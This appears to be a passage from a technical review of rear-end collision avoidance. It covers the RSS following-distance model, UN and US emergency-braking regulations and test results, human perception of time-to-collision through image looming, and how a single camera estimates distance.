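
Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) address this choice in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with the rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. It is one of five rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that they developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Another rule is not to hit anyone from behind, which they express as a minimum following distance.

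The calculation for a stopped obstacle does not cover this case, because a leader that brakes keeps moving for a while and its braking distance counts in the follower's favour. Like the rule that de Gelder and colleagues describe, RSS assumes a hard-braking leader and a delayed response, but it also allows for the follower accelerating during the delay. The minimum distance is

v × r + ½ × a × r² + (v + a × r)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

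or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the follower's speed, u the leader's speed and r the follower's response time. The follower accelerates at no more than a while it is responding and then brakes at b or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than B.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave regulators to set these values. The example below uses a speed of 120 km/h for both cars, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of at least 7 m/s² by the follower and at most 8 m/s² by the leader.

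| Term | What it represents | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v × r | Travel at the initial speed during the response time | 16.7 m |
| ½ × a × r² | Extra travel because the follower is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v + a × r)² ÷ (2 × b) | The follower's braking distance | 84.2 m |
| − u² ÷ (2 × B) | The leader's braking distance | −69.4 m |
| Total | Minimum distance | about 32 m |

Thirty-two metres is a headway of 0.95 seconds, close to the shortest average among the drivers in Loulizi and colleagues' recordings.

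If a follower comes closer than the minimum, the model treats the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". Once the response time is over, the follower must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, as long as the leader does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proved that no collisions occur in the lengthwise part of the model, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Its method carries the proof over to Python code that can run in a simulator. Both proofs rely on the assumed braking rates and do not show that those rates are correct.

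The minimum distance depends heavily on those rates. It falls to 22 metres if the leader can brake only at 7 m/s² and rises to 46 metres at 10 m/s². If the leader could stop instantly, the follower would have to stay 101 metres back, as if the car ahead were a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the leader can brake very hard leads to "extremely defensive driving". They want self-driving cars to avoid this because it would confuse other drivers and hold up traffic.

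Choosing the follower's own braking rate involves a similar trade-off. If another driver moves in 25 metres ahead at the same speed, the distance is below the minimum, so the follower has to brake at 7 m/s² although the gap is not shrinking. A rate of 4 m/s² would make the response gentler, but it would lengthen the minimum distance to 95 metres, and on a busy motorway other cars would keep moving into that space.

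As its critics say, RSS is too cautious with some parameter values and rests on optimistic assumptions with others. The optimistic assumptions are the more serious problem at high speed. A leading car that runs into something can stop in a much shorter distance than it could by braking. A follower that had obeyed RSS perfectly, keeping the 32-metre minimum gap at 120 km/h, would then have 15 metres left after its response time and would hit the wreck at about 108 km/h. Braking alone can prevent this crash only if the follower leaves a much longer gap or learns about the obstacle before the leader hits it.

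### What the rules require

The formula for required TTC appears almost unchanged in UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When another vehicle cuts in, the system has to avoid a collision if

TTC > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The required TTC assumes a car that responds in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It is counted from the moment the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The automated car must avoid a collision only if the intruding vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then, and only if that vehicle holds a steady speed below the automated car's.

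For a car at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, and a truck cutting in at 80 km/h, the criterion gives 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres. If the truck is doing 60 km/h, it gives 2 seconds, or 38 metres. This is a better rule than a fixed threshold, but it assumes a single braking rate. On a wet road where the car could brake at only 4 m/s², avoiding the 80 km/h truck would take 2.1 seconds. The formula also doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

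For other situations, the regulation compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two models of how drivers respond and uses them to determine which crashes the system should prevent and which nobody could. The models cover vehicles cutting in, vehicles leaving the lane and vehicles braking ahead.

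Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN (2020) treaty record. It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, and the limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023. Governments adopted a further supplement in June 2025, which mainly concerns lane changes, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

The UN's rule for emergency braking in ordinary cars, Regulation 152, demands much less. Under its 02 series of amendments, the system must work from 10 to 60 km/h. It must avoid a stationary car from up to 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it may still hit the car at 35 km/h. A car would just meet both limits if it always began braking at 7 m/s² when the TTC fell to about 0.8 seconds. The rule therefore allows a system to brake only once the driver has almost no chance of steering clear. At 120 km/h, far above the range the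 rule covers, the same system would hit a stopped car at 98 km/h. The European Union has required emergency braking for other vehicles on every new car since July 2024, but a car can meet that requirement without being able to stop automatically from motorway speed.

The American standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter. Hulshof (2026), in *FMVSS 127*, describes it as widely regarded as the toughest mandatory standard for emergency braking in any major market, though his employer sells equipment for testing such systems. Under the text in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the brakes must come on automatically when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h. The track tests cover a narrower range, and in all of them the car must avoid contact:

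- With a stopped vehicle ahead, the car approaches at 10 to 80 km/h and has to stop by itself. In further tests at 70 to 100 km/h, the test driver presses the brake about one second after the warning.
- With a vehicle ahead doing 20 km/h, the car approaches at 40 to 80 km/h without the driver's help, or at 70 to 100 with it.
- With a leader that brakes, both cars start at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 metres apart, and the leader slows at 0.3 to 0.5 g (about 3 to 5 m/s²).

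The first two tests begin at a TTC of 5 seconds, which at 80 km/h is 111 metres from a stopped vehicle. Under the assumptions in the table of stopping distances, the system has to start responding by a TTC of 2.1 seconds to pass at that speed. If it responded at the same TTC while travelling at 120 km/h, it would hit a stopped car at 69 km/h. The standard requires the brakes to work at 120 km/h, but no test checks whether they prevent a crash at that speed.

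Conditions on the track are also favourable. The surface is dry and has enough grip for the car to decelerate at nearly 10 m/s², and all the tests against other vehicles take place in daylight. There are no bridges or signs overhead, and no other objects within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path. On a real motorway, such objects make it hard for a coarse radar to pick out a stopped car. The standard does check for false alarms with a test in which the car approaches a steel plate, like those used to cover holes during roadworks, and must not brake hard for it.

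### How well emergency braking performs

The largest set of recent results comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that tests cars for insurers. Its current test uses a car, a motorcycle and a truck trailer as targets, at 50, 60 and 70 km/h. More than 70% of the 85 vehicles it tested from the 2025 model year earned "good" or "acceptable", the top two ratings. So did more than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested before it announced its 2026 awards.

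Carmakers have improved quickly. When IIHS introduced the test, only three of the first ten small SUVs reached those ratings, and only the Subaru Forester was rated good, according to Fleet Forward's *Few Small SUVs Performed Well in Crash Prevention Test*. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different kinds of vehicle, but that difference probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 30% to more than 70%.

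The weakest systems still fail well below motorway speed. In IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, every vehicle rated poor hit the motorcycle in the middle of the lane in tests at 50 km/h, and some barely slowed down. Most also braked too little for the car target at 60 km/h to qualify for the remaining tests. They usually warned the driver of the car and the trailer in time, so an attentive driver might still have avoided those crashes.

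A good rating at 70 km/h is weak evidence of how a car will perform at 120 km/h. With the same delay and braking rate as before, a car needs 37 metres to stop from 70 km/h and 96 metres from 120 km/h, so the system has to recognise the obstacle more than two and a half times as far away. Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that they had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an announcement by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency responsible for FMVSS 127. The announcement gives no impact speeds or failure rates, so readers cannot tell how far the cars fell short of the standard.

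Emergency braking also has trouble with vehicles that are not directly ahead. The American motoring organisation AAA tested four 2026 models at intersections. They avoided collisions in the standardised scenarios, but three of the four crashed when another vehicle turned into their path, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026).

NHTSA cites its own results as a reason to give carmakers more time. The extension is only a proposal, despite the title of the agency's announcement. NHTSA published it on 24 November 2026 and opened it to public comment. It would move the deadline for most carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA makes the change final. The agency kept that date in November 2024, when it made small corrections and rejected other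 requests for changes (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The industry has also challenged the standard in court, but the case has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal an "unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group finds it odd that the same government department is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA is concerned that systems that brake earlier and harder may also brake when nothing is there, and it has asked for data on how often this happens and how dangerous it is.

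## How human drivers see and time an approaching collision

An emergency braking system can measure closing speed with radar, but a driver has to judge it by eye. In daylight, drivers can see a stopped car from well over 200 metres away. It is harder to tell that the car has stopped, because to a driver doing 120 km/h it looks much like a car travelling at the same speed. The moving car's image stays the same size, while the stopped car's image grows, but slowly at first. How well people judge this growth also matters for automated cars, since carmakers that use only cameras argue that people can drive using their eyes.

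### Time-to-collision from a growing image

In 1976 the psychologist David Lee showed that an approaching object's image contains enough information to calculate the TTC without knowing the object's size, distance or speed. Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, part of the documentation for a simulated driver, sets out the steps.

An object that is much narrower than its distance from the viewer fills a visual angle of about

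angle = width ÷ distance

in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). As the object approaches, the angle grows at a rate of

growth rate = width × closing speed ÷ distance²

Researchers call this growth looming. When the angle is divided by its growth rate, the width cancels out, and so does one of the distances:

tau = angle ÷ growth rate = distance ÷ closing speed = TTC

A stopped car 1.8 metres wide and 200 metres ahead spans an angle of 0.009 radians in the driver's view. At a closing speed of 33.3 metres per second, that angle grows by 0.0015 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives a tau of 6 seconds. A truck 2.5 metres wide at 278 metres spans the same angle, but at the same closing speed the angle grows by only 0.00108 radians per second, which gives a tau of 8.3 seconds. The faster growth of the car's image shows that the driver would reach the car first.

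According to Green, in *Rear End Collisions*, the astronomer Fred Hoyle described the relationship before Lee, in his 1957 novel *The Black Cloud*, but Lee recognised its importance for driving.

Like TTC, tau assumes a steady closing speed, so it gives the wrong time if either vehicle is braking or accelerating. The driver must also be able to see the other vehicle's image growing. At a steady closing speed, the growth rate quadruples each time the distance halves. For the stopped car, it is 0.0015 radians per second at 200 metres, 0.006 at 100 metres and 0.024 at 50 metres, when 1.5 seconds remain. Green describes a short transition in which the growth goes from undetectable to obvious. When the growth is too slow for Eclipse's simulated driver to perceive tau, the software sets the TTC to 99 seconds.

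### Braking by the change in tau

Lee also proposed that drivers could control their braking by watching how fast tau changes. Without braking, tau falls by one second every second, a rate of −1. Braking slows the fall, because the closing speed is now shrinking along with the distance. Differentiating distance ÷ closing speed gives

rate of change of tau = −1 + distance × deceleration ÷ closing speed²

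The steady deceleration that would stop the car just as it reaches a stationary obstacle is closing speed² ÷ (2 × distance). Substituting this gives

rate of change of tau = −1 + actual deceleration ÷ (2 × deceleration needed)

When a driver is braking exactly hard enough to stop at an obstacle, time-to-collision changes at a rate of −0.5. If the rate is closer to zero, the car will stop short of the obstacle, and if it is further below zero, the car will hit it unless the driver brakes harder. A car travelling at 120 km/h, 100 metres from an obstacle, needs to decelerate at 5.6 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² is too weak and gives a rate of −0.64, while braking at 7 m/s² is more than enough and gives −0.37. A driver could use the rate to judge braking without knowing the distance or the speed.

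However, the rule does not help a driver decide when to start braking, because the rate before braking is −1 whether the obstacle is 50 or 500 metres away.

In *Visual Control of Braking*, Yilmaz and Warren (1995) tested the rule in a simulation where participants used a brake to control their deceleration as they approached an object. In some trials the object stood on a checkerboard floor, which provided information about distance, speed and size. In others there was no background, so participants could use only the growth of the object's image. The mean rate of change of tau during braking was −0.51. From the way participants adjusted the brake, Yilmaz and Warren made two estimates of the critical value, −0.44 and −0.52, both close to Lee's figure. Neither the floor nor the size of the object had an overall effect.

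The mean of −0.51 is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who brakes steadily and stops right at the object will produce a rate of −0.5, whatever information they use. It is more persuasive that removing the floor had no effect, because someone who relied on distance and speed should have braked worse without it.

In later simulations, reported in Rock and Greville-Harris's *Tau(dot) as a potential control variable in visually guided braking* (2006), braking performance was broadly compatible with Lee's rule, but it did deteriorate when there was no ground surface to show speed and distance. Participants also did no better in situations that should have made tau easier to estimate. People may therefore use tau when braking, but they probably use other information too.

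*A Test of the Tau-Dot Hypothesis of Braking Control* (2006) studied braking in real cars fitted with measuring instruments. Drivers approached a visual target at different speeds, with different times left to reach it, and tried to stop as close to it as they could. The results gave little support to Lee's rule and fitted better with the idea that drivers estimate the deceleration they need and adjust the brakes to match. As evidence about driving, this study deserves more weight than the simulations, although its drivers knew they had to stop at the target and were not in an emergency.

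### What drivers may use instead

*Measuring drivers' visual information needs during braking* (Saffarian, de Winter and Senders, 2015) describes a model in which the driver compares the current deceleration with the constant deceleration needed to stop in the distance left, speed² ÷ (2 × distance), and adjusts the brake in proportion to the difference. With perfect vision, this would produce the same stop as holding tau's rate of change at −0.5. Experimenters can distinguish between the two strategies only by examining drivers' mistakes or by withholding some of the information.

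Another theory, affordance control, holds that drivers keep the deceleration they need within what the car can manage, rather than aiming for a particular deceleration. Saffarian and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 40 m/s, 100 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. Steady braking at 2 m/s² would avoid a collision, but the driver could also brake at 6 m/s², or wait until the gap was 50 metres and brake at 4 m/s². All three are safe, so it is not surprising that drivers brake in different ways.

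This theory assumes drivers have some idea of how hard their car can brake, which is doubtful in an emergency at high speed. Green says that few drivers ever brake harder than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), about two-thirds of what a car can normally achieve. He also says people tend to assume stopping distance is proportional to speed, so they expect it to double between 30 and 60 miles an hour, but braking distance quadruples.

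Saffarian and colleagues also tested whether drivers could brake from memory. They asked 24 people in a driving simulator to stop at marked positions on the road, and blanked the screen at the start of half the braking trials. When the stopping position was 6 seconds or more away, drivers stopped too early with the screen blank, and their stopping positions varied more. In a separate test, the same people underestimated distances by 70%. Drivers evidently need to keep watching the road as they brake, because the distance they perceive at the start is a poor guide.

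People also combine tau with other information in simpler timing tasks. In *Perceptual Control of Interceptive Timing* (Tresilian, 1991), participants timed their actions to glowing objects in the dark, so the experimenter could control exactly what they saw. The results suggested that they used other variables as well as tau, some of which need not be visual.

### Judging when a vehicle will arrive

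In another kind of experiment, people watch an approaching vehicle until it disappears from view, then signal when they think it would have arrived. This tests their sense of timing without requiring them to control a brake. (Saffarian and colleagues, citing Hancock and Manser, use "time to arrival" instead of TTC when the target is something like a stop line.)

Saffarian and colleagues, citing Schiff and Detwiler (1979) and Caird and Hancock (1994), report that people usually underestimate TTC substantially, and that the error grows as TTC gets longer. Underestimating is the safer error for someone deciding when to brake. But people's estimates are least accurate at long TTCs, when a driver on a motorway would have the most time to use them. An average can also hide individual judgements that were too late.

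In *The estimation of time-to-collision as a function of visual stimulation*, Cavallo, Laya and Laurent had experienced drivers and beginners ride as passengers towards a stationary obstacle on a circuit and indicate when they expected to hit it. The experienced drivers tended to use time and distance information, while the beginners relied on speed and distance. Some of the ability to judge time directly may therefore come with practice.

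Speed also affects the estimates. In *Time-to-Collision Estimation in a Simulated Driving Task*, participants watched videos filmed from a car approaching a stationary target and pressed a pedal when they thought the car would hit it. The picture disappeared at a fixed time or a fixed distance before the collision, or stayed on until the end. Approach speed had the greatest influence in all three experiments, and accuracy was better at higher speeds. Watching for eight seconds instead of one made little difference. When the picture disappears at a fixed distance, a faster car has less time left, so the task is easier. But at a fixed time before the collision, a faster car is farther from the target, so the target's image grows more slowly. If people relied only on how quickly the image was growing, they should find the task harder at higher speeds.

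Young children may ignore speed when judging how soon a vehicle will arrive. Hoffmann (1994), in *Estimation of time to vehicle arrival*, showed people of different ages 24 film clips of a vehicle approaching at 27 to 56 km/h. Each clip ended when the vehicle was 20, 60 or 100 metres away. Children aged 5 and 6 based their estimates on distance. At 60 metres, the slowest vehicle would have taken 8.1 seconds to arrive and the fastest 3.9 seconds, but a child who considered only distance would give the same answer for both.

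An object's size also influences judgements, although it cancels out of the formula for tau. *Two's a Crowd* (2025) reports from earlier studies that people asked which of two objects will arrive first tend to choose a large, distant object over a small, near one. Patricia DeLucia's experiments in the 1990s helped establish this effect.

People may make this mistake because they judge arrival by how fast an image grows. Suppose a truck 2.5 metres wide is 60 metres away and a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide is 40 metres away, both approaching at 15 metres per second. The motorcycle will arrive in 2.7 seconds and the truck in 4. But the truck's image is twice as wide and grows faster, at 0.0104 radians per second compared with 0.0075. Someone who goes by growth rate instead of tau will expect the truck first. This is dangerous for motorcyclists when a driver is deciding whether to pull out of a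 side road. Gould's *Perceptual Errors in Judging the Approach of Motor Vehicles* cites evidence that people judge the arrival of smaller vehicles less accurately than that of larger ones.

Assumptions about size can cause a different error. Stewart, Lishman and Cudworth, in *An alternative source of time-to-collision*, argue that when a collision is still many seconds away, drivers have to supplement tau with estimates of distance and speed. If they estimate distance from an object's familiar size, they may mistake a child for an adult farther away. A 1.1-metre child at 50 metres fills the same visual angle as a 1.7-metre adult at 77 metres. Stewart and colleagues suggest that such errors may cause over half of child pedestrian casualties in Britain, though that is a large share for a single mistake.

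### How fast an image must grow before drivers notice

A driver can use tau only if they can see the image growing. The most common figure for the minimum growth rate a driver can detect is 0.003 radians per second, equivalent to an object at arm's length getting about 2 millimetres wider every second.

Hoffmann and Mortimer (1996), in *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles*, asked four groups of people to compare closing speeds as ratios. They could do this only when the image of the car ahead grew faster than about 0.003 radians per second. Above that rate, perceived closing speed rose with roughly the 0.8 power of the real speed, so an approach twice as fast seemed about 1.7 times as fast. Engineering students found ratios easier than the general population did and gave more accurate ratings, so the measured threshold depended partly on how well people understood the task.

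Crash reconstructions have produced estimates about ten times higher. Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer (2014) conclude in *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction "Thresholds" of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity* that 0.003 is the true detection threshold. Green considers that too low for ordinary driving because it comes from experiments under highly favourable conditions. He also rejects the highest estimate he cites, 0.0275, which comes from crash data, and suggests 0.004 to 0.008 for normal drivers in good daylight.

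Part of the disagreement is probably about what the threshold means. A participant watching for movement can report it as soon as it becomes visible, but a driver on a motorway routinely sees the images of other cars grow and shrink, and has to recognise when one of them is dangerous. Braking time therefore indicates when the driver recognised the danger, which may be later than when the movement became visible.

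There may be no sharp threshold. *Dynamic Estimation of Oncoming Vehicle Range and Range Rate* tested the assumption that people cannot detect growth below a certain rate, and found evidence against it. Detecting the growth was more like picking out a faint signal from noise, with people more likely to notice it when it was faster. A figure such as 0.003 is still useful for a calculation, but it doesn't mean that every driver will notice at the same distance.

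### When drivers start to brake

Van der Horst (1989), in *Time-to-collision as a measure for critical behaviour in traffic*, asked drivers to approach a stationary object and start braking at the last moment they thought they could still stop. At higher speeds, drivers started braking with more time left before collision, but the increase was smaller than a constant braking rate would require.

A driver who brakes at 5 m/s², for example, must start braking at a TTC of 1.4 seconds to stop from 50 km/h and 2.8 seconds to stop from 100 km/h. A driver who starts at 2.2 seconds from 100 km/h has to brake at 6.3 m/s². Drivers who behave like those in van der Horst's experiment therefore have to brake harder at higher speeds.

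In *Time-to-collision as a cue for decision-making in braking*, van der Horst interprets experimental results as support for the idea that drivers use TTC both to decide when to brake and to control how hard. *Choice of Time-Headway in Car-Following and the Role of Time-to-Collision Information* reached a similar conclusion for drivers following another car. The TTC when the lead car began to brake affected both when the following driver started braking and how that driver controlled the braking. But these findings do not show whether drivers get TTC from tau, because drivers could also estimate it by judging distance and closing speed separately.

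The usual approach to an unexpected emergency is to allow the driver a fixed reaction time. Green's 2000 review gave 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected one, such as brake lights coming on, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering the car's path. Jiao and colleagues cite studies with average reaction times of 1 to 1.3 seconds, which fall within this range. Summala objected that even very surprised drivers can react within a second if the situation is urgent enough.

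In *A farewell to brake reaction times*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) studied how drivers respond in real traffic, using recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. They estimated how fast the image of the vehicle ahead was growing from the video, and when the driver began to brake from the deceleration data.

After exclusions, 323 events remained. Drivers braked in 309 of them, steered without braking in four, and did nothing in ten, all of which were crashes. Drivers who looked at the road before the collision or closest approach therefore almost always reacted. The results do not describe drivers who never looked up, because the exclusions included 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at that moment.

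How soon drivers braked depended on how urgent the situation was when they saw it. Markkula and colleagues measured urgency as 1 ÷ tau, and drivers' behaviour changed at about 0.2 per second, which is a TTC of 5 seconds. In 142 events, the driver looked back at the road after the urgency had passed that level. All but one of these drivers braked within a second, after an average of 0.42 seconds. In the other 122 events that could be analysed for timing, the driver was watching as the danger developed. Two-thirds of these drivers braked within a second of the urgency reaching 0.2, while 16% braked before it did and 18% took longer.

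Brake lights explained much less. They were on throughout 59% of the events and off throughout another 7%, so in two-thirds of cases the driver could not have been reacting to seeing them come on. In the rest, drivers usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes as much as five or six seconds after.

On this evidence, a 1.5-second reaction time depends partly on the situation. If an experimenter measures from when the brake lights come on, the result includes the time before the image of the vehicle ahead grows quickly enough to alarm the driver. In the simulator studies that Markkula and colleagues re-examined, average reaction times ranged from 1 to 3 seconds in the same basic scenario, depending on how quickly it became urgent.

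Markkula and colleagues note that drivers who reacted early may have avoided trouble so easily that their cases never counted as near-crashes, leaving only the late reactions in the data. To check this, they used the timing pattern from real traffic to predict average reaction times in the simulator studies, where this kind of selection could not occur. The predictions explained 73% of the variation, so selection probably did not create the pattern, though it may still have affected the exact figures.

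A fixed threshold also fails to explain why drivers who see the same image growth brake at different times. Markkula and colleagues suggest that the brain accumulates noisy evidence that braking is necessary, and that the driver brakes when the total reaches a certain level. The total reaches that level almost at once when the image grows quickly, but slow growth makes the evidence build slowly, so the timing varies a lot. Brake lights add to the evidence, while an indicator showing that the car ahead is about to leave the lane counts against braking.

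Simulator experiments by Durrani and colleagues support this account, according to *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026). Drivers in those experiments did not react at fixed values of TTC or looming. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that used evidence-accumulation models for braking, crossing the road and other traffic decisions. In several comparisons, these models predicted the timing of responses better than fixed delays or thresholds did. But they did not consistently do better than other kinds of model, and most of the publications did not test them on new data.

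### Noticing a stopped car at motorway speed

Suppose that a driver notices the growth at 0.003 radians per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². Rearranging the equation for the growth rate gives the distance at which the driver notices that the gap is closing:

distance = √(width × closing speed ÷ threshold)

For a driver approaching a stopped car 1.8 metres wide at 120 km/h, this distance is 141 metres, or 4.2 seconds before impact. The driver needs a TTC of at least 3.9 seconds to stop, so there is about a third of a second to spare.

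| Speed | Distance at which the driver notices | TTC available | TTC required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 91 m | 6.6 s | 2.5 s |
| 80 km/h | 115 m | 5.2 s | 3.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 129 m | 4.6 s | 3.5 s |
| 120 km/h | 141 m | 4.2 s | 3.9 s |
| 130 km/h | 147 m | 4.1 s | 4.1 s |
| 150 km/h | 158 m | 3.8 s | 4.5 s |

A faster driver notices the stopped car from farther away, but that distance grows only with the square root of speed, so the time available falls. The time needed to brake rises in proportion to speed. The two times are equal at about 130 km/h, a common motorway speed limit in Europe. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², they are equal at about 94 km/h.

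The choice of threshold makes a large difference. The next table keeps the speed at 120 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking rate.

| Growth rate the driver notices | Distance | TTC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 radians per second | 141 m | 4.2 s | Stops with 12 m to spare |
| 0.004 radians per second | 122 m | 3.7 s | Hits the car at 35 km/h |
| 0.008 radians per second | 87 m | 2.6 s | Hits the car at 88 km/h |
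| 0.02 radians per second | 55 m | 1.6 s | Hits the car at 116 km/h |

The driver can stop in time only with the most favourable threshold. With Green's range of 0.004 to 0.008, the driver crashes unless there is room to steer round the car, and steering round it would still be barely possible at 0.008.

Drivers also notice wider obstacles from farther away. With a threshold of 0.003, the driver notices a truck 2.5 metres wide at 167 metres, but a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide only at 94 metres. At that distance the driver cannot stop in time and hits the motorcycle at 80 km/h.

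Some of the assumptions are optimistic about the driver. Markkula and colleagues found that drivers increase their braking gradually, though faster in more urgent situations. Taking one second to reach 7 m/s² at a steady rate has about the same effect as an extra half-second of delay, which is more than the margin at 120 km/h. A driver who never brakes harder than 0.5 g would hit the car at 53 km/h even after noticing it at 141 metres.

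Other assumptions are too pessimistic. The 1.5-second reaction time may already include some of the time the driver needs to notice the growth, so adding all of it after that point could count part of the delay twice. This matters most for the threshold of 0.02, because the drivers in Markkula and colleagues' recordings usually braked within a second of reaching it. With a one-second reaction time, the impact speed in the last row of the table falls from 116 to 103 km/h.

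It is also unclear whether a threshold from those recordings applies to a stopped car on a motorway. Markkula and colleagues found that a growth rate of 0.02 radians per second marked the change in behaviour about as well as a TTC of 5 seconds did. For a car 1.8 metres wide, both thresholds are reached at a distance of 18 metres if the closing speed is 13 km/h, as might happen in dense traffic. At a closing speed of 120 km/h, the TTC reaches 5 seconds at 167 metres, but the image is then growing at only 0.0022 radians per second, probably too slowly for the driver to notice. The growth rate does not reach 0.02 until the car is 55 metres away. Data in which the two thresholds nearly coincide cannot show which one drivers would follow when the distances at which they are reached differ by more than 100 metres.

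Green says no studies of looming have tested drivers who come upon a stopped or slow vehicle while travelling at high speed on a freeway. The experiments behind the thresholds mostly involve one car following another at a fairly short distance. He describes a crash in which a driver travelling at 60 to 65 miles an hour (97 to 105 km/h) hit a stopped tanker truck. The driver reported seeing the truck about 12 seconds before the collision and assuming it was moving normally, then noticing a problem at 4 or 5 seconds and recognising an emergency at about 3 seconds. Green calculates that the truck's image was growing by about 0.004 radians per second at 4.5 seconds before the collision and 0.0097 at 3 seconds. These rates fit his suggested range, but they rely on one person's recollection of a frightening event.

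Drivers also use cues other than looming. Hazard lights, a queue beyond the stopped car or other drivers swerving can warn them well before the car's image has grown noticeably. A driver who expects a hazard also reacts faster. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds instead of 1.5, the driver could stop within 141 metres from speeds up to about 142 km/h.

Drivers' expectations can also delay their responses. In the videos that Markkula and colleagues studied, some of the drivers who reacted latest faced a vehicle that had done something drivers would not normally expect. For example, one slower vehicle signalled to leave the motorway but then stayed in its lane and stopped.

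## How a camera estimates distance and closing speed

As a camera approaches a stopped car, the car's image grows just as it does for a driver, but the camera records it as a grid of pixels. The number of pixels the car spans limits how precisely software can estimate the distance and closing speed.

### From pixels to metres

In a pinhole camera, the simplest model of a lens, light passes in straight lines through a single point and lands on the sensor behind it. Similar triangles then give

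image width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is the distance from the lens to the sensor divided by the width of one pixel. A longer focal length magnifies the scene but narrows the view. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 24 pixels at 150 metres.

If the software knows the car's real width, it can rearrange the formula to get the distance:

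distance = focal length × real width ÷ image width

Differentiating this with respect to the image width shows how far one pixel of error shifts the estimate:

error per pixel = focal length × real width ÷ image width² = distance² ÷ (focal length × real width)

When a camera estimates a car's distance from the width of its image, a one-pixel error in that width causes a distance error that grows with the square of the distance. A car farther away has a smaller image, so one pixel is a larger percentage of its width. The distance estimate is off by about the same percentage, which is also a percentage of a longer distance.

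| Distance | Image width | Error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 72 pixels | 0.7 m |
| 100 m | 36 pixels | 2.8 m |
| 150 m | 24 pixels | 6.3 m |
| 200 m | 18 pixels | 11.1 m |

An error of 6 metres at a distance of 150 metres is only 4%, which is tolerable. The error in closing speed can be much larger if the software calculates it from the difference between two distance estimates. If two estimates 0.1 seconds apart are each wrong by 6 metres in opposite directions, the closing speed is wrong by about 120 metres per second. The true closing speed for a car approaching a stationary object at 120 km/h is 33 metres per second.

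The software also has to identify the object, because it uses an assumed width to estimate distance. If it assumes a width of 1.8 metres for a car that is 2 metres wide and 150 metres away, it estimates the distance as 135 metres.

### Other routes to distance

Software can avoid guessing the width by using the road. If the road is flat and the camera's height is known, the point where the tyres meet the road gives the distance:

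distance = focal length × camera height ÷ pixels below the horizon

For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the tyres of a car 150 metres away appear 19 pixels below the horizon, and an error of one pixel changes the distance estimate by 8 metres. The estimate also depends on knowing exactly where the horizon is. A bump that tilts the camera by a tenth of a degree moves the horizon by 3.5 pixels. Unless the software corrects for this, it will estimate the distance as 126 or 184 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. A slope in the road causes similar errors.

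In the early 2000s, Stein, Mano and Shashua at Mobileye derived limits on how accurately one camera can measure distance and closing speed. Their paper, *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, uses those limits to decide what a cruise control would need to perform well. They also built the system into a test vehicle. A later patent application by Stein, Ferencz and Avni relies on the fact that a vehicle's width does not change. The software measures the width over many frames and smooths the results with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with each new measurement. It then calculates the distance in later frames from the smoothed width.

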